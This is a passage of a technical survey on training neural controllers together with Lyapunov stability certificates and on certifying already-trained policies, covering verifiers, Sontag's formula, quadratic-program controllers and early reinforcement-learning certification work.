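# Training neural controllers together with Lyapunov certificates, and certifying policies that are already trained

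## What a stability certificate proves and two ways to obtain one

A controller is a rule for choosing the input to a physical system, such as a motor torque or a steering angle, based on the system's current state. A neural controller is a neural network that serves as this rule, with parameters that an optimizer has fitted to data or simulated experience. Neural controllers often do well in tests, but tests cover only the starting conditions tried. Engineers who want to put such a controller into a car, a robot or a power grid also need to know how it behaves from other starting conditions.

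The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that a system is stable, meaning that it settles at its target, if there is a function of its state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. This function, called a Lyapunov function, is a certificate because anyone who has it can check the claim without trusting the controller's designer. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, also covers certificates for other properties, including barrier functions, which show that a system never leaves a safe set, and contraction metrics, which show that trajectories move closer together.

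Researchers get a Lyapunov function for a neural controller in one of two ways. Some train the controller and the function together, so that the controller can be adjusted until the proof succeeds. Others take a controller already trained by reinforcement learning or imitation, keep it fixed, and search for a function that proves it is stable.

### The Lyapunov conditions

The state x is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system will move. For a pendulum, these numbers are the angle and the angular velocity. The plant is the physical system without its controller. In discrete time, it maps a state x and an input u to the next state, f(x, u). A controller, or policy, π chooses the input from the state. Substituting u = π(x) gives the closed loop g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which maps each state to the next. An equilibrium is a state that g leaves unchanged,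 and we choose coordinates so that the target equilibrium is at 0. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target.

A Lyapunov function V meets three conditions on a region around the target:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x in the region;
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every state x ≠ 0 in the region.

The decrease condition is the hardest of the three to establish because it involves V, the plant and the controller all at once. A designer can guarantee the other two by choosing the form of V. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines V as the absolute difference between a network's output at x and its output at the target, plus a weighted distance from the target. This V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the network's parameters.

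Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) explain in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* why decrease implies convergence. Along a trajectory, the values of V decrease but cannot fall below zero, so they approach some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay in a closed shell of states away from the target, where the one-step drop in V has a positive minimum. Repeated drops of at least that size would eventually take V below c. So c must be zero, and the state converges to the target.

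This argument assumes that the trajectory never leaves the region where the decrease condition holds. A sublevel set of V can guarantee this. Let B be the region of interest, usually a box, and let S be the states in B with V(x) < ρ for a chosen ρ. Suppose the decrease condition holds on S and no state in S jumps out of B in one step. Then the successor of any state in S is in B and has V below ρ, so it is also in S. Trajectories that start in S stay there and converge, so S lies inside the region of attraction. The second condition is needed because a discrete step can jump past the edge of the box to a state where V is low again. To rule this out, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, keep ρ below the smallest value of V on a band around the box, wide enough to contain any one-step successor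 that lands outside the box.

In continuous time, a differential equation gives the state's velocity f(x, π(x)), and the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0, which means that V's rate of change along the trajectory is negative. This condition requires V to have a gradient, whereas in discrete time V need only be continuous (*Lyapunov functions for Morse-Smale synchronisation diffeomorphisms*, 2025). Networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, have kinks where no gradient exists. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) therefore use a one-sided derivative along the direction of motion in *Hyperlyve*.

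### Two problems with the same conditions

| | Given | Find | Such that, for every x ≠ 0 in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc certification | plant f and policy π | V with V(0) = 0 | V(x) > 0 and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) |
| Joint training | plant f | π, and V with V(0) = 0 | V(x) > 0 and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) |

Post hoc certification searches over functions only. If the policy fails to converge from some state, no V will ever cover that state. Joint training can repair the policy instead. It also needs a goal beyond the conditions themselves, since a tiny region around the target is often easy to certify and of little use, and Yang and colleagues accordingly ask for the policy and V that make the volume of S as large as possible. (One can also search for a control Lyapunov function, a V that some admissible input can lower at every state, and compute the controller from it afterwards.)

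The map from (x1, x2) to (0.5 x1 + 2 x2, 0.5 x2) is stable from every starting state, because x2 halves at each step and x1 follows it to zero. The obvious candidate for V, the squared distance x1² + x2², fails to certify this because trajectories can move away from the origin before they converge to it. From (0, 1), for example, the next state is (2, 0.5), and V rises from 1 to 4.25.

Putting more weight on x2 fixes this. With V = x1² + 8 x2², V falls from 8 to 6 on the same step. The one-step change in V from any state (x1, x2) is −0.75 x1² + 2 x1x2 − 2 x2², which is negative everywhere except at the target. V falls by at least 6.7 percent at every step.

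If an input u acts on the first coordinate, its next value becomes 0.5 x1 + 2 x2 + u. Choosing u = −1.5 x2 reduces the weight on x2 from 2 to 0.5, and squared distance now works as V. It falls from 1 to 0.5 in one step from (0, 1), and it falls from every other nonzero state too. Post hoc certification changes V to suit the dynamics, while joint training can also change u so that a simple V works.

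The map without an input also shows why the certified region can be smaller than the checked region. Suppose x1² + 8 x2² was checked only on the box where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. At the state (0, 0.9), which is in the box, V falls from 6.48 to 4.86, but the next state is (1.8, 0.45), outside the box. For this V, no state in S leaves the box in one step as long as ρ is at most 4/3. With ρ = 4/3, the certified region is an ellipse clipped by the sides of the box. It reaches only about 0.41 along the x2 axis, though the true region of attraction is the whole plane.

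### Why a certification attempt fails

The stable map was bound to have a suitable V, because converse Lyapunov theorems show that every asymptotically stable closed loop has a Lyapunov function. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) traces their history. Lyapunov himself settled the linear case. José Luis Massera proved the first converse theorem for asymptotic stability, and in 1955 he and Jaroslav Kurzweil each submitted a proof that V can be smooth. Vladimir Zubov described a V that covers the whole region of attraction and rises to 1 at its boundary.

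Bof and colleagues give a short proof that a certificate exists for closed loops that converge exponentially fast. Let V(x) be the sum of the squared distances from the target over the first N states of the trajectory that starts at x. Moving one step along the trajectory drops the first term and adds a new one at the end, so V changes by the squared distance after N steps minus the squared distance now. This change is negative once N is large enough that every trajectory ends up closer to the target than it began. For the map above, N = 5 is enough and N = 4 falls just short. (V resembles the value function in reinforcement learning, which also sums over future steps but usually applies a discount factor that shrinks later terms.) Writing V down this way requires knowing the trajectories, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find a certificate, though for linear maps a matrix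 equation gives a quadratic V directly.

Certification can fail for three reasons. The policy may not be stable on the whole region, in which case no Lyapunov function V exists there. A V may exist, but outside the family of functions being searched. Or the candidate V may be valid, but the verifier, the program that has to prove the conditions, ran out of precision or time.

Even a simple stable system may have no Lyapunov function in the chosen family. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) describes a stable polynomial system in the plane that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. The system is ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, and V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves it stable. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) rules out ratios of polynomials as well. These functions fail because trajectories can grow enormously before they shrink. From (1,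 10), for example, the first coordinate climbs to about 810. This counterexample depends on the unbounded plane, because stable polynomial systems that converge exponentially near the target do have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions, though possibly of high degree. Other stable planar systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function even in a small neighbourhood of the target. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) constructs one of degree seven, and *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) constructs one of degree three.

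Verifiers are limited by the difficulty of the problem itself as well as by slow software. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a Lyapunov function made of ReLU units is co-NP-complete. A violating state is easy to confirm once found, but for all known methods of ruling out violations, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

It is often hard to tell which cause is responsible. A state where V rises, such as (0, 1) under squared distance, shows that this V is not a valid certificate, but the policy may still be stable. If a simulated trajectory settles somewhere other than the target, however, the policy is at fault.

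### Sampled checks and proofs over a region

For the same map, V = x1² + 7 x2² is a slightly underweighted candidate. It falls along both axes and rises only where the ratio of x1 to x2 lies between 1 and 5/3, in two thin wedges that cover about 8 percent of all directions. Ten states in random directions miss both wedges about 44 percent of the time, and the candidate then appears valid. A denser sample would soon reveal the problem in two dimensions, but a grid with a hundred points per axis has ten thousand states in two dimensions and a trillion in six, and it still leaves the gaps between grid points unchecked. Training has the same limitation. As Ledesma Martin and Pauli note, when the training loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at the training samples, but the rest of the region still needs a proof. Verifiers supply that proof, mostly in one of three ways.

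Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers use logic to search for a violation of the decrease condition, which is a nonzero state x in the region with V(g(x)) ≥ V(x). If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses the SMT solver dReal to prove the certificate's conditions over a region for a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. Yang and colleagues observe that such solvers work poorly when the controller, dynamics and V are all complicated, and that earlier work with them produced only simple controllers.

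Mixed-integer programming maximizes V(g(x)) − V(x) over a small cell of states, and the cell passes if the maximum is negative. Each ReLU unit that could be on or off within the cell gets a variable restricted to 0 or 1, which encodes the network exactly. However, the standard encoding requires the plant's dynamics to be piecewise linear. Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid this restriction by bounding the true dynamics between linear functions on every cell. A pass is still a proof, but loose bounds can make a cell fail even if V decreases from every state in it.

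Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. If the input to a ReLU unit ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) bounds the unit's output from above, and any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. Passing such lines back through policy, plant and V yields one linear bound on the decrease over a whole box. When the bound is too loose to decide, branch-and-bound splits the box and bounds each piece. A cruder method, bounding each term separately, shows why smaller boxes help. For V = x1² + 8 x2² and both coordinates between 1 and 2, the change in V is at most −0.67, but bounding its three terms separately gives −0.75 + 8 − 2 = 5.25, which is too loose to show that V decreases. With both coordinates between 1 and 1.1, the same method gives −0.33, which proves the decrease on that box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier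 alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a branch-and-bound verifier that uses bound propagation and handles tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, when its budget runs out, "unknown".

The decrease shrinks to zero at the target, which makes it hard to verify nearby. In the crude arithmetic, a box that extends a distance h either side of the target gets the bound 2h², which is positive however small h is, so splitting never finishes. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, and they acknowledge that this does not establish convergence to the target. The iron ball does converge from close by, because the eigenvalues of its linearized closed loop all have negative real parts.

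Verifiers also help find V, through counterexample-guided training. A learner fits V to sampled states, with a loss that is positive wherever V fails to decrease. The verifier then searches the whole region for violations, and the learner adds the violating states to its data and retrains, until the verifier finds none. Yarbrough and colleagues illustrate one round on the polynomial system above. A candidate V with eight ReLU units cuts the plane into sixteen pieces, on each of which V is linear, and their verifier returns counterexamples from ten of them. Between calls to the verifier, many implementations add a search that takes less compute, using gradient steps to move sampled states toward the worst violation they can find. Yarbrough and colleagues hold the closed loop fixed, so each counterexample changes only V, whereas in the joint scheme of Ledesma Martin and Pauli its gradient also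 updates the controller's parameters.

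## Computing the controller from a control Lyapunov function

Post hoc certification starts with a policy, and joint training searches for one. With a control Lyapunov function, the designer can leave the policy out of the search, and a formula or a small optimization computes each input while the system runs. The idea dates from the 1980s and works best for control-affine plants, in which the input enters linearly:

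dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u

Motor-driven robots usually have this form, with u as the torques. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate a(x) + b(x)u, where a = ∇V · F is the rate with no input and b = ∇V · G is how much each unit of input adds to that rate.

V is a control Lyapunov function on a region if it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and every other state in the region has an admissible input u with a(x) + b(x)u < 0. When inputs are unlimited, a large enough input of the right sign satisfies this inequality wherever b(x) ≠ 0, so the inequality condition reduces to a(x) < 0 at every state x ≠ 0 where b(x) = 0.

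### Artstein's theorem and Sontag's formula

Picking a suitable input separately at each state could produce a controller that jumps about from one state to the next. Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that this is avoidable. If a control-affine plant has a smooth control Lyapunov function, it also has a stabilizing controller that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the target. His proof doesn't construct the controller, as *From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024) points out. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied an explicit formula. For a single input it is

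u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting this into a + bu gives dV/dt = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative at every state except the target.

Sontag's formula comes from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal controller for a linear system with a quadratic cost. The linear system here is dz/dt = az + bv, with a and b held constant at their values at the current state, and the running cost is b²z² + v². The optimal input is v = −bpz, where p is the positive solution of the Riccati equation b²p² − 2ap − b² = 0. Solving for p and setting z = 1 gives the formula.

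For the controller to be continuous at the target, V must also have the small control property, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, from any nonzero state closer than δ to the target, some input smaller than ε makes V fall. *On continuation and convex Lyapunov functions* (2023) notes that this property does not always hold. For example, it fails for dx/dt = x + x²u with V = x²/2. Here b = x³ is nonzero away from the target, so V is a control Lyapunov function. But at a positive x, V falls only if u < −1/x, so the required input grows without limit as the state approaches the target.

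### The smallest input that makes V fall

Sontag's formula is one choice among many. Another is to apply the smallest input that achieves a stated rate of decrease, a rule that *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) attributes to Freeman and Kokotović:

minimize |u|² subject to a(x) + b(x)u ≤ −λV(x)

The constant λ > 0 sets how fast V must shrink. Once the controller has measured x, the values of a, b and V are known, so the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program. Because there is only one constraint, the program has a closed-form solution. If a + λV ≤ 0, V already decays fast enough without control, and u = 0. Otherwise, u is the point nearest zero on the boundary of the constraint, which for a single input is −(a + λV)/b.

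Real actuators add limits such as u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max, and with several inputs a solver then has to find the answer at every control step. There may be no answer. To keep the program solvable, designers add a slack variable δ ≥ 0 and penalize it with a weight p:

minimize |u|² + pδ² subject to a(x) + b(x)u ≤ −λV(x) + δ and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

### Three controllers for one scalar plant

The plant dx/dt = −x³ + u shows how much the choice of input matters. With V = x²/2, dV/dt = −x⁴ + xu, so a = −x⁴ and b = x. If λ = 2 and the input is unlimited, the quadratic program requires −x⁴ + xu ≤ −x², which u = 0 satisfies whenever |x| ≥ 1. A designer who prefers linear dynamics could instead choose u = x³ − x, which cancels the cubic term and gives dx/dt = −x. The last column gives the total penalty, the integral of x² + u² over time, starting from x = 3.

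| Controller | Input u | Closed loop dx/dt | u at x = 3 | Largest input size | Cost from x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 0 outside (−1, 1); x³ − x inside | −x³ outside; −x inside | 0 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Sontag's formula | x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1) | −x√(x⁴ + 1) | −0.17 | 0.44 | 1.70 |
| Cancelling the cubic | x³ − x | −x | 24 | unlimited | 90 |

All three controllers stabilize the plant, and the same V is a Lyapunov function for each closed loop. The cubic term already pushes the state toward the target, but the third controller opposes it, applying 24 units of input at x = 3. Sontag's formula leaves nearly all of the cubic term in place, and its input shrinks toward zero far from the target.

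For this cost, Sontag's formula is optimal. More generally, a version of the formula adapted to a chosen cost is optimal if the level sets of V have the same shape as those of the value function (*Data-Driven Nonlinear Stabilization Using Koopman Operator*, 2019). Every symmetric V satisfies this condition in one dimension, but V has to be chosen more carefully in higher dimensions. Bongard and Lohmann (2026) use the LQR value function as V in *Control Lyapunov Functions for Optimality in Sontag-Type Control*. Their controller minimizes an ordinary quadratic cost near the target and a cost that depends on V farther away.

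### What the slack gives up

With slack, the program guarantees only dV/dt ≤ −λV + δ. If δ is nonzero at a state, the required decrease fails there, and the certificate no longer covers that state. V may still fall, but the constraint allows it to rise once δ exceeds λV.

The unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, illustrates each case. Take V = x²/2 and λ = 2 again. For positive x, the decrease constraint becomes u ≤ −2x, so the program without slack is solvable only up to x = 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the full input u = −1 still lowers V, but too slowly to meet the constraint. Beyond 1, no admissible input keeps the state from moving away from the origin. In both of these ranges, a program with slack returns an input equal or close to −1, and the solver reports no error.

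Slack can also keep the state from reaching the target where the original program was solvable. While the input is within its limits, minimizing u² + pδ² gives u = −2px³/(1 + px²). Near the target, this input is roughly proportional to x³, which is too weak to counter the unstable term x. The state therefore settles at 1/√p instead of 0, or at 0.1 for p = 100. A larger p moves the resting point closer to the target, but no finite p makes the target stable. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) cites a matching general result that no value of p guarantees even local stability for programs that combine a softened decrease constraint with a barrier constraint. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that such programs can also create stable resting points away from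 the target.

Some of this damage is avoidable. In the example, penalizing pδ instead of pδ², with p at least 4, makes the slack exactly zero wherever the original constraint is solvable. *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics* (2020) recovers exponential stability when a scaled total of the slack over time stays finite. This condition fails at the false resting point above, where δ stays at 1/p forever and the total is infinite. According to *Concave Comparison Functions for Accelerating Constrained Lyapunov Decay* (2025), however, solvers rarely return a slack of exactly zero, and close to the target even a rounding error is large compared with V.

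### Training V without a policy network

For control-affine plants, a learner can train V without ever representing a policy. At a fixed state, dV/dt is linear in u, so over a box of admissible inputs it reaches its minimum at a vertex. If each input u_i lies between −m_i and m_i, the best choice is −m_i where b_i is positive and m_i where b_i is negative. The control Lyapunov condition with limits, including a decay rate λ, becomes

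a(x) − Σ m_i |b_i(x)| + λV(x) ≤ 0.

The left side of the inequality depends only on the plant, V and V's gradient. Training can penalize its positive values at sampled states, and a verifier can then bound it over the whole region. The vertex input would make a harsh controller because it always applies full effort, but its existence shows that the quadratic program has a solution. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) also learns V first and then computes the controller from it. Extensions of Sontag's formula handle limited inputs, so finding a stabilizing controller reduces to finding V.

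In discrete time the vertex argument fails because V(f(x, u)) is generally not linear in u. For example, the map from the previous section has next state (0.5 x1 + 2 x2 + u, 0.5 x2). With squared distance as V and input limits of −3 and 3, the best input from (0, 1) is u = −2, which is in the interior of the box. V(f(x, u)) is convex in u in this example, but with a neural V or learned dynamics it can have several local minima. Proving that a good input exists then means searching among them at every state, which an explicit policy makes unnecessary.

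Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, trained neural certificates for both stability and safety in continuous time. Their certificate V is zero at the goal, at most c on the safe states and above c on the unsafe ones, so a trajectory that starts safe and keeps lowering V cannot become unsafe. They also allow for uncertain parameters such as mass. The decrease constraint is linear in those parameters, so an input that satisfies it at a few extreme values also satisfies it at every weighted average of them. The controller solves a quadratic program to find the input closest to a nominal one, such as the LQR's, with one decrease constraint per extreme value.

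Training uses a second network, called a proof controller, which supplies an input for computing dV/dt in the loss and is meant to show that the quadratic program has a solution. Training also solves the program at each training state and increases the loss where the program needs slack. The proof controller is dropped at run time, leaving V and the quadratic program.

They tested seven simulated tasks against robust model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of inputs at every step and applies the first. Their controller took 4 to 19 milliseconds per step on a laptop, while MPC took 173 to 337. On a Segway that had to duck under an obstacle, their controller stayed safe in every trial, while the better MPC setting stayed safe in 21 percent. On a satellite rendezvous, the safety rates were 100 percent for their controller and 39 percent for MPC. However, the MPC baseline used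 a linearized model, a disadvantage on strongly nonlinear tasks. Where linearization worked well, MPC was often more accurate. On a nine-state quadrotor, for example, both methods were always safe, but the final error was 0.10 for MPC and 0.46 for their controller.

These certificates are not proofs, because Dawson and colleagues trained them on random samples and found small violations of the decrease condition on fine grids. For the quadrotor, the largest violation was 0.00019, on a two-dimensional slice with the other seven states set to zero. They argue that small, sparse violations might cause only temporary overshoots, but acknowledge that good simulation results cannot replace rigorous verification. Most of their controllers also allow slack in the decrease condition, with listed penalty weights ranging from 7 for a drone landing near the ground to 10⁸ for one of the car models.

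### Two certificates with proofs

*Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (Dai and Permenter, 2022) uses polynomials instead of neural networks and obtains full proofs with input limits. The hard part is proving that every state in the certified region, except the target, has an admissible input that achieves the required decrease in V. The paper proves the equivalent statement that if no admissible input achieves this decrease at x, then x is the target or lies outside the certified region, where V(x) ≥ ρ. The "if" condition covers infinitely many inputs, but because the decrease condition is linear in the input, it is enough to check the vertices of the admissible set, which leaves a finite list of polynomial inequalities.

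They prove such a statement with sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial equal to a sum of squares cannot be negative, and convex optimization can find the squares. Despite the paper's title, checking a fixed V is a convex problem, but searching for V is not. They search by alternating between updating V and updating the auxiliary polynomials in the proof. This enlarges the certified region step by step but may stop at a local optimum.

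The pendulum has a 1 kg mass on a 0.5 m arm and a torque limit of 4.6 N·m, slightly less than the 4.9 N·m needed to hold it horizontal. With a fourth-degree V, the certified region around the upright position includes hanging straight down at rest, and each optimization takes about 0.15 seconds. For a quadrotor with 13 states and limited rotor thrust, the certified region includes hovering states 10 metres from the target with a roll of 100 degrees, and each optimization takes about 615 seconds.

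They also tried searching for an explicit polynomial controller instead. On the quadrotor, the search took 11 seconds for a linear controller and 1,540 seconds for a cubic one, and it ran out of memory at 128 GB for a fifth-degree one. On a two-dimensional system with V fixed, allowing any admissible input gave a larger certified region than any of the polynomial controllers they tested. The vertex method scales poorly with the number of inputs, since a box of m inputs has 2^m vertices, but four rotors give only 16.

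Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, verified neural networks for plants with unlimited inputs. For V, they target the value function of an optimal control problem, which is the lowest total cost of driving each state to the origin. This cost is infinite at states that no input can drive to the origin, so they use a hyperbolic tangent to transform it into a function W that is below 1 exactly where stabilization is possible. W satisfies a partial differential equation, and the network's loss combines its error in satisfying that equation at random points with its error on numerically computed optimal trajectories.

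Their main example is a reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a planar system with no global quadratic control Lyapunov function. They tried to compute optimal trajectories from 3,000 starting states, and the solver succeeded for roughly half. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units on these trajectories and 300,000 random points. The SMT solver dReal verified a region clearly larger than those from a quadratic, a rational and a sixth-degree sum-of-squares V. A network trained on the trajectories alone failed to extrapolate beyond the area they covered.

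The decrease in W vanishes near the target, so the proof uses a verified quadratic V there and W farther out. W guarantees that the state enters a sublevel set where the quadratic V applies, which completes the proof that the state reaches the target.

The quadratic functions were competitive. On an inverted pendulum, Liu and colleagues verified in 10 milliseconds that the LQR value function is a global control Lyapunov function, whereas earlier work had trained a network with 1,545 parameters for a local one. But this verification is easy because torque is unlimited. The condition then applies only where b = 0, and the pendulum's gravity term is multiplied by b, so it drops out of the check. With a torque limit like Dai and Permenter's, the check would have to account for gravity. Liu and colleagues leave bounded inputs to future work.

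### Compared with a neural policy

Without a policy network, the verifier has fewer layers to bound, and the controller may use any input that lowers V. How much this freedom helps depends on the controller it is compared with. Dai and Permenter's region was visibly smaller with polynomial controllers. When Liu and colleagues fixed the controller to the near-optimal law derived from W, the largest verified sublevel set shrank only slightly, from W ≤ 0.8334 to W ≤ 0.8317. A quadratic program can still be useful when an explicit law is available. *Parameter-Dependent Control Lyapunov Functions for Stabilizing Nonlinear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025) obtains such a law together with V, but recommends the quadratic program where actuator limits are a concern because the program typically gives smaller inputs.

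The quadratic program must be solved at every control step, whereas a neural policy needs only one pass through a network, always returns an input, and is continuous if its activation functions are. The program can become infeasible, for instance when the real plant differs from the model, and slack then hides the failure because the solver still returns an input. The solution can also jump or grow very large where b is close to zero. The continuous-time proof assumes that the input changes continuously with the state, but a digital controller holds each input until the next solution is ready.

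Some methods, such as Ledesma Martin and Pauli's, combine the two by training an explicit controller alongside a structured control Lyapunov function. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains only V and computes the input from its gradient with a fixed formula, so it needs neither a policy network nor a solver. One term of the formula, clipped to the input limits, cancels the plant's own effect on V, and a second, bounded term makes V fall. The first term cancels the plant's effect even when that effect already lowers V. For dx/dt = −x³ + u and V = x²/2, it equals x³ until it reaches its limit, so the controller would counteract the same cubic term that the quadratic program leaves in place.

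## Early attempts to certify trained policies and why they resist

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to lower its expected total cost. This doesn't produce a Lyapunov function, so an engineer who wants a stability proof must either find a Lyapunov function afterwards or restrict the learner beforehand. Perkins and Barto (2002) restricted the learner in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and warned that checking a finished policy in every possible situation may be difficult or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

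### Restricting the learner to safe choices

Their agent chooses which of several hand-designed controllers will run for the next second, rather than choosing inputs directly. Suppose that from every state outside the goal set, every available choice either reaches the goal or lowers some positive function V by at least Δ > 0. Then the system reaches the goal from a starting state x within V(x)/Δ steps, rounded up. The proof holds for any learning algorithm at any stage of training, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses.

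One of Perkins and Barto's test systems is a simulated pendulum with angle θ from upright, angular velocity ω and acceleration sin θ + u. The torque u is limited to 0.225, less than a quarter of gravity's torque on a horizontal pendulum, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to gain energy. Its energy, 1 + cos θ + ω²/2, equals 2 when it stands upright at rest and changes at the rate ωu, so pushing in the direction of motion raises it. They designed two controllers that do this, one stronger than the other, and set V to 2 minus the energy. When V reaches zero, the torque switches off and the pendulum's own dynamics carry it to upright. V is zero at every state with energy 2, so it proves only that the pendulum reaches this energy.

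They compared this agent with three less restricted ones, training each 25 times.

| Controllers the agent can choose | Is the trained policy sure to reach the goal? | Success in the first ten test trials | Mean time to goal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers | Yes | 100% | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus full torque in either direction | No | 96.0% | 19.8 s |
| Full torque in either direction | No | 82.4% | 19.5 s |
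| Full torque in either direction, plus a clipped LQR | No | 50.4% | 18.7 s |

The restricted agent was reliable from the start but ended up slowest, though it was still faster than the stronger energy-raising controller alone, which takes 24.8 seconds. Energy rises slowly near the turning points of a swing, where ω is close to zero. The faster agents push against the motion there to turn the pendulum around sooner. This briefly lowers the energy, so V rises and no longer certifies their policies.

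The agent with four controllers also lost a guarantee when its training ended. During training, it chose at random 10 percent of the time, which ensured it would eventually reach the goal with probability one. Without this exploration, a policy could apply a constant torque forever and leave the pendulum in a cycle that never reaches the goal. Some of this agent's test trials did run out of time.

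### Checking a grid with a margin

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) use a neural network to choose the torque directly. They model the partly unknown plant with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error range to each prediction. The algorithm updates the policy, holds it fixed, and searches for the largest sublevel set of V that it can certify. It then collects more data inside that set and repeats.

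For the certificate, the algorithm checks V at the points of a grid. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and suppose the one-step change in V varies by at most L per unit of distance. If V falls by more than Lτ at every grid point in the sublevel set, even under the worst prediction in the error range, then it also falls at every state in between. The constant is

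L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V,

where L_V, L_f and L_π bound the steepness of V, the plant and the policy. With L_V = L_f = 1, raising L_π from 1 to 10 raises the required margin from 3τ to 12τ. Offsetting this takes a grid with four times as many points per axis, which means 16 times as many points in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in six.

They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, so it falls once it tilts past a certain angle. The policy had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The initial controller came from a model with too low a mass and no friction, and it stabilized the pendulum only in a small region. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

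The theorem requires the error ranges to hold at all states at once with high probability. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower ranges that hold with high probability at each state separately, so their certificate is weaker than the theorem's. A fixed margin also cannot work right next to the target, where the decrease in V shrinks to zero, so they assume that the initial policy is stable in a small region there.

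Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, used the same grid check but held the policy fixed and trained only V. The policy was a linear LQR controller with clipped torque, again on a simulated pendulum, so they tested how well a neural V fits a given closed loop, not whether it can certify a neural policy. Their V is the squared length of a network's output. Each layer maps zero, and no other input, to zero, so V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the network's parameters.

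Training starts from the largest sublevel set that passes the grid check. The algorithm simulates the system from states just outside this set and labels them safe if they enter it within a fixed number of steps. It then adjusts V so that a sublevel set includes the safe states, and checks the grid again. After repeated rounds, the certified set covered most of the true region of attraction, which Richards and colleagues estimated by simulation. The LQR's quadratic V covered less. A sixth-degree polynomial V from sum-of-squares programming also covered less, because it could not account for the clipped torque. However, the certified set can shrink when an update makes V rise somewhere, which tends to happen near the target.

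### Bounding a fixed network with quadratic constraints

In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) certified a network that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The network had two layers of 32 tanh units, which squash their inputs smoothly into the range from −1 to 1.

If the input v to a tanh unit stays between −r and r, its output w lies between the lines αv and v, where α = tanh(r)/r, which is equivalent to the quadratic constraint (w − αv)(v − w) ≥ 0. The test searches for a quadratic V that decreases for all outputs that satisfy these constraints, including some the real network never produces. It multiplies each constraint's left side by a nonnegative weight, adds the results to the change in V, and requires the total to be negative. Since the added terms are never negative, the change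 in V must be negative.

For a linear plant, the requirement becomes a matrix inequality that is linear in both the weights and the coefficients of V. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, can then find both together. A second matrix inequality keeps the certified ellipsoid inside the region where the assumed input bounds hold.

A larger r allows a larger region but also admits many more outputs that the network never produces, and the inequality may then have no solution. The lower slope α falls from 0.997 at r = 0.1 to 0.76 at r = 1 and 0.33 at r = 3. Yin and colleagues used r = 0.1 for the first layer in their pendulum example, so this layer is almost linear throughout the certified region.

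The pendulum itself is nonlinear, so the analysis treats both the difference between θ and sin θ and the torque limit as additional bounded terms. This certifies an ellipse of starting states, all within 0.73 radians (42 degrees) of upright. The certificate covers balancing but not swinging up from below.

### Why a discounted value function can rise

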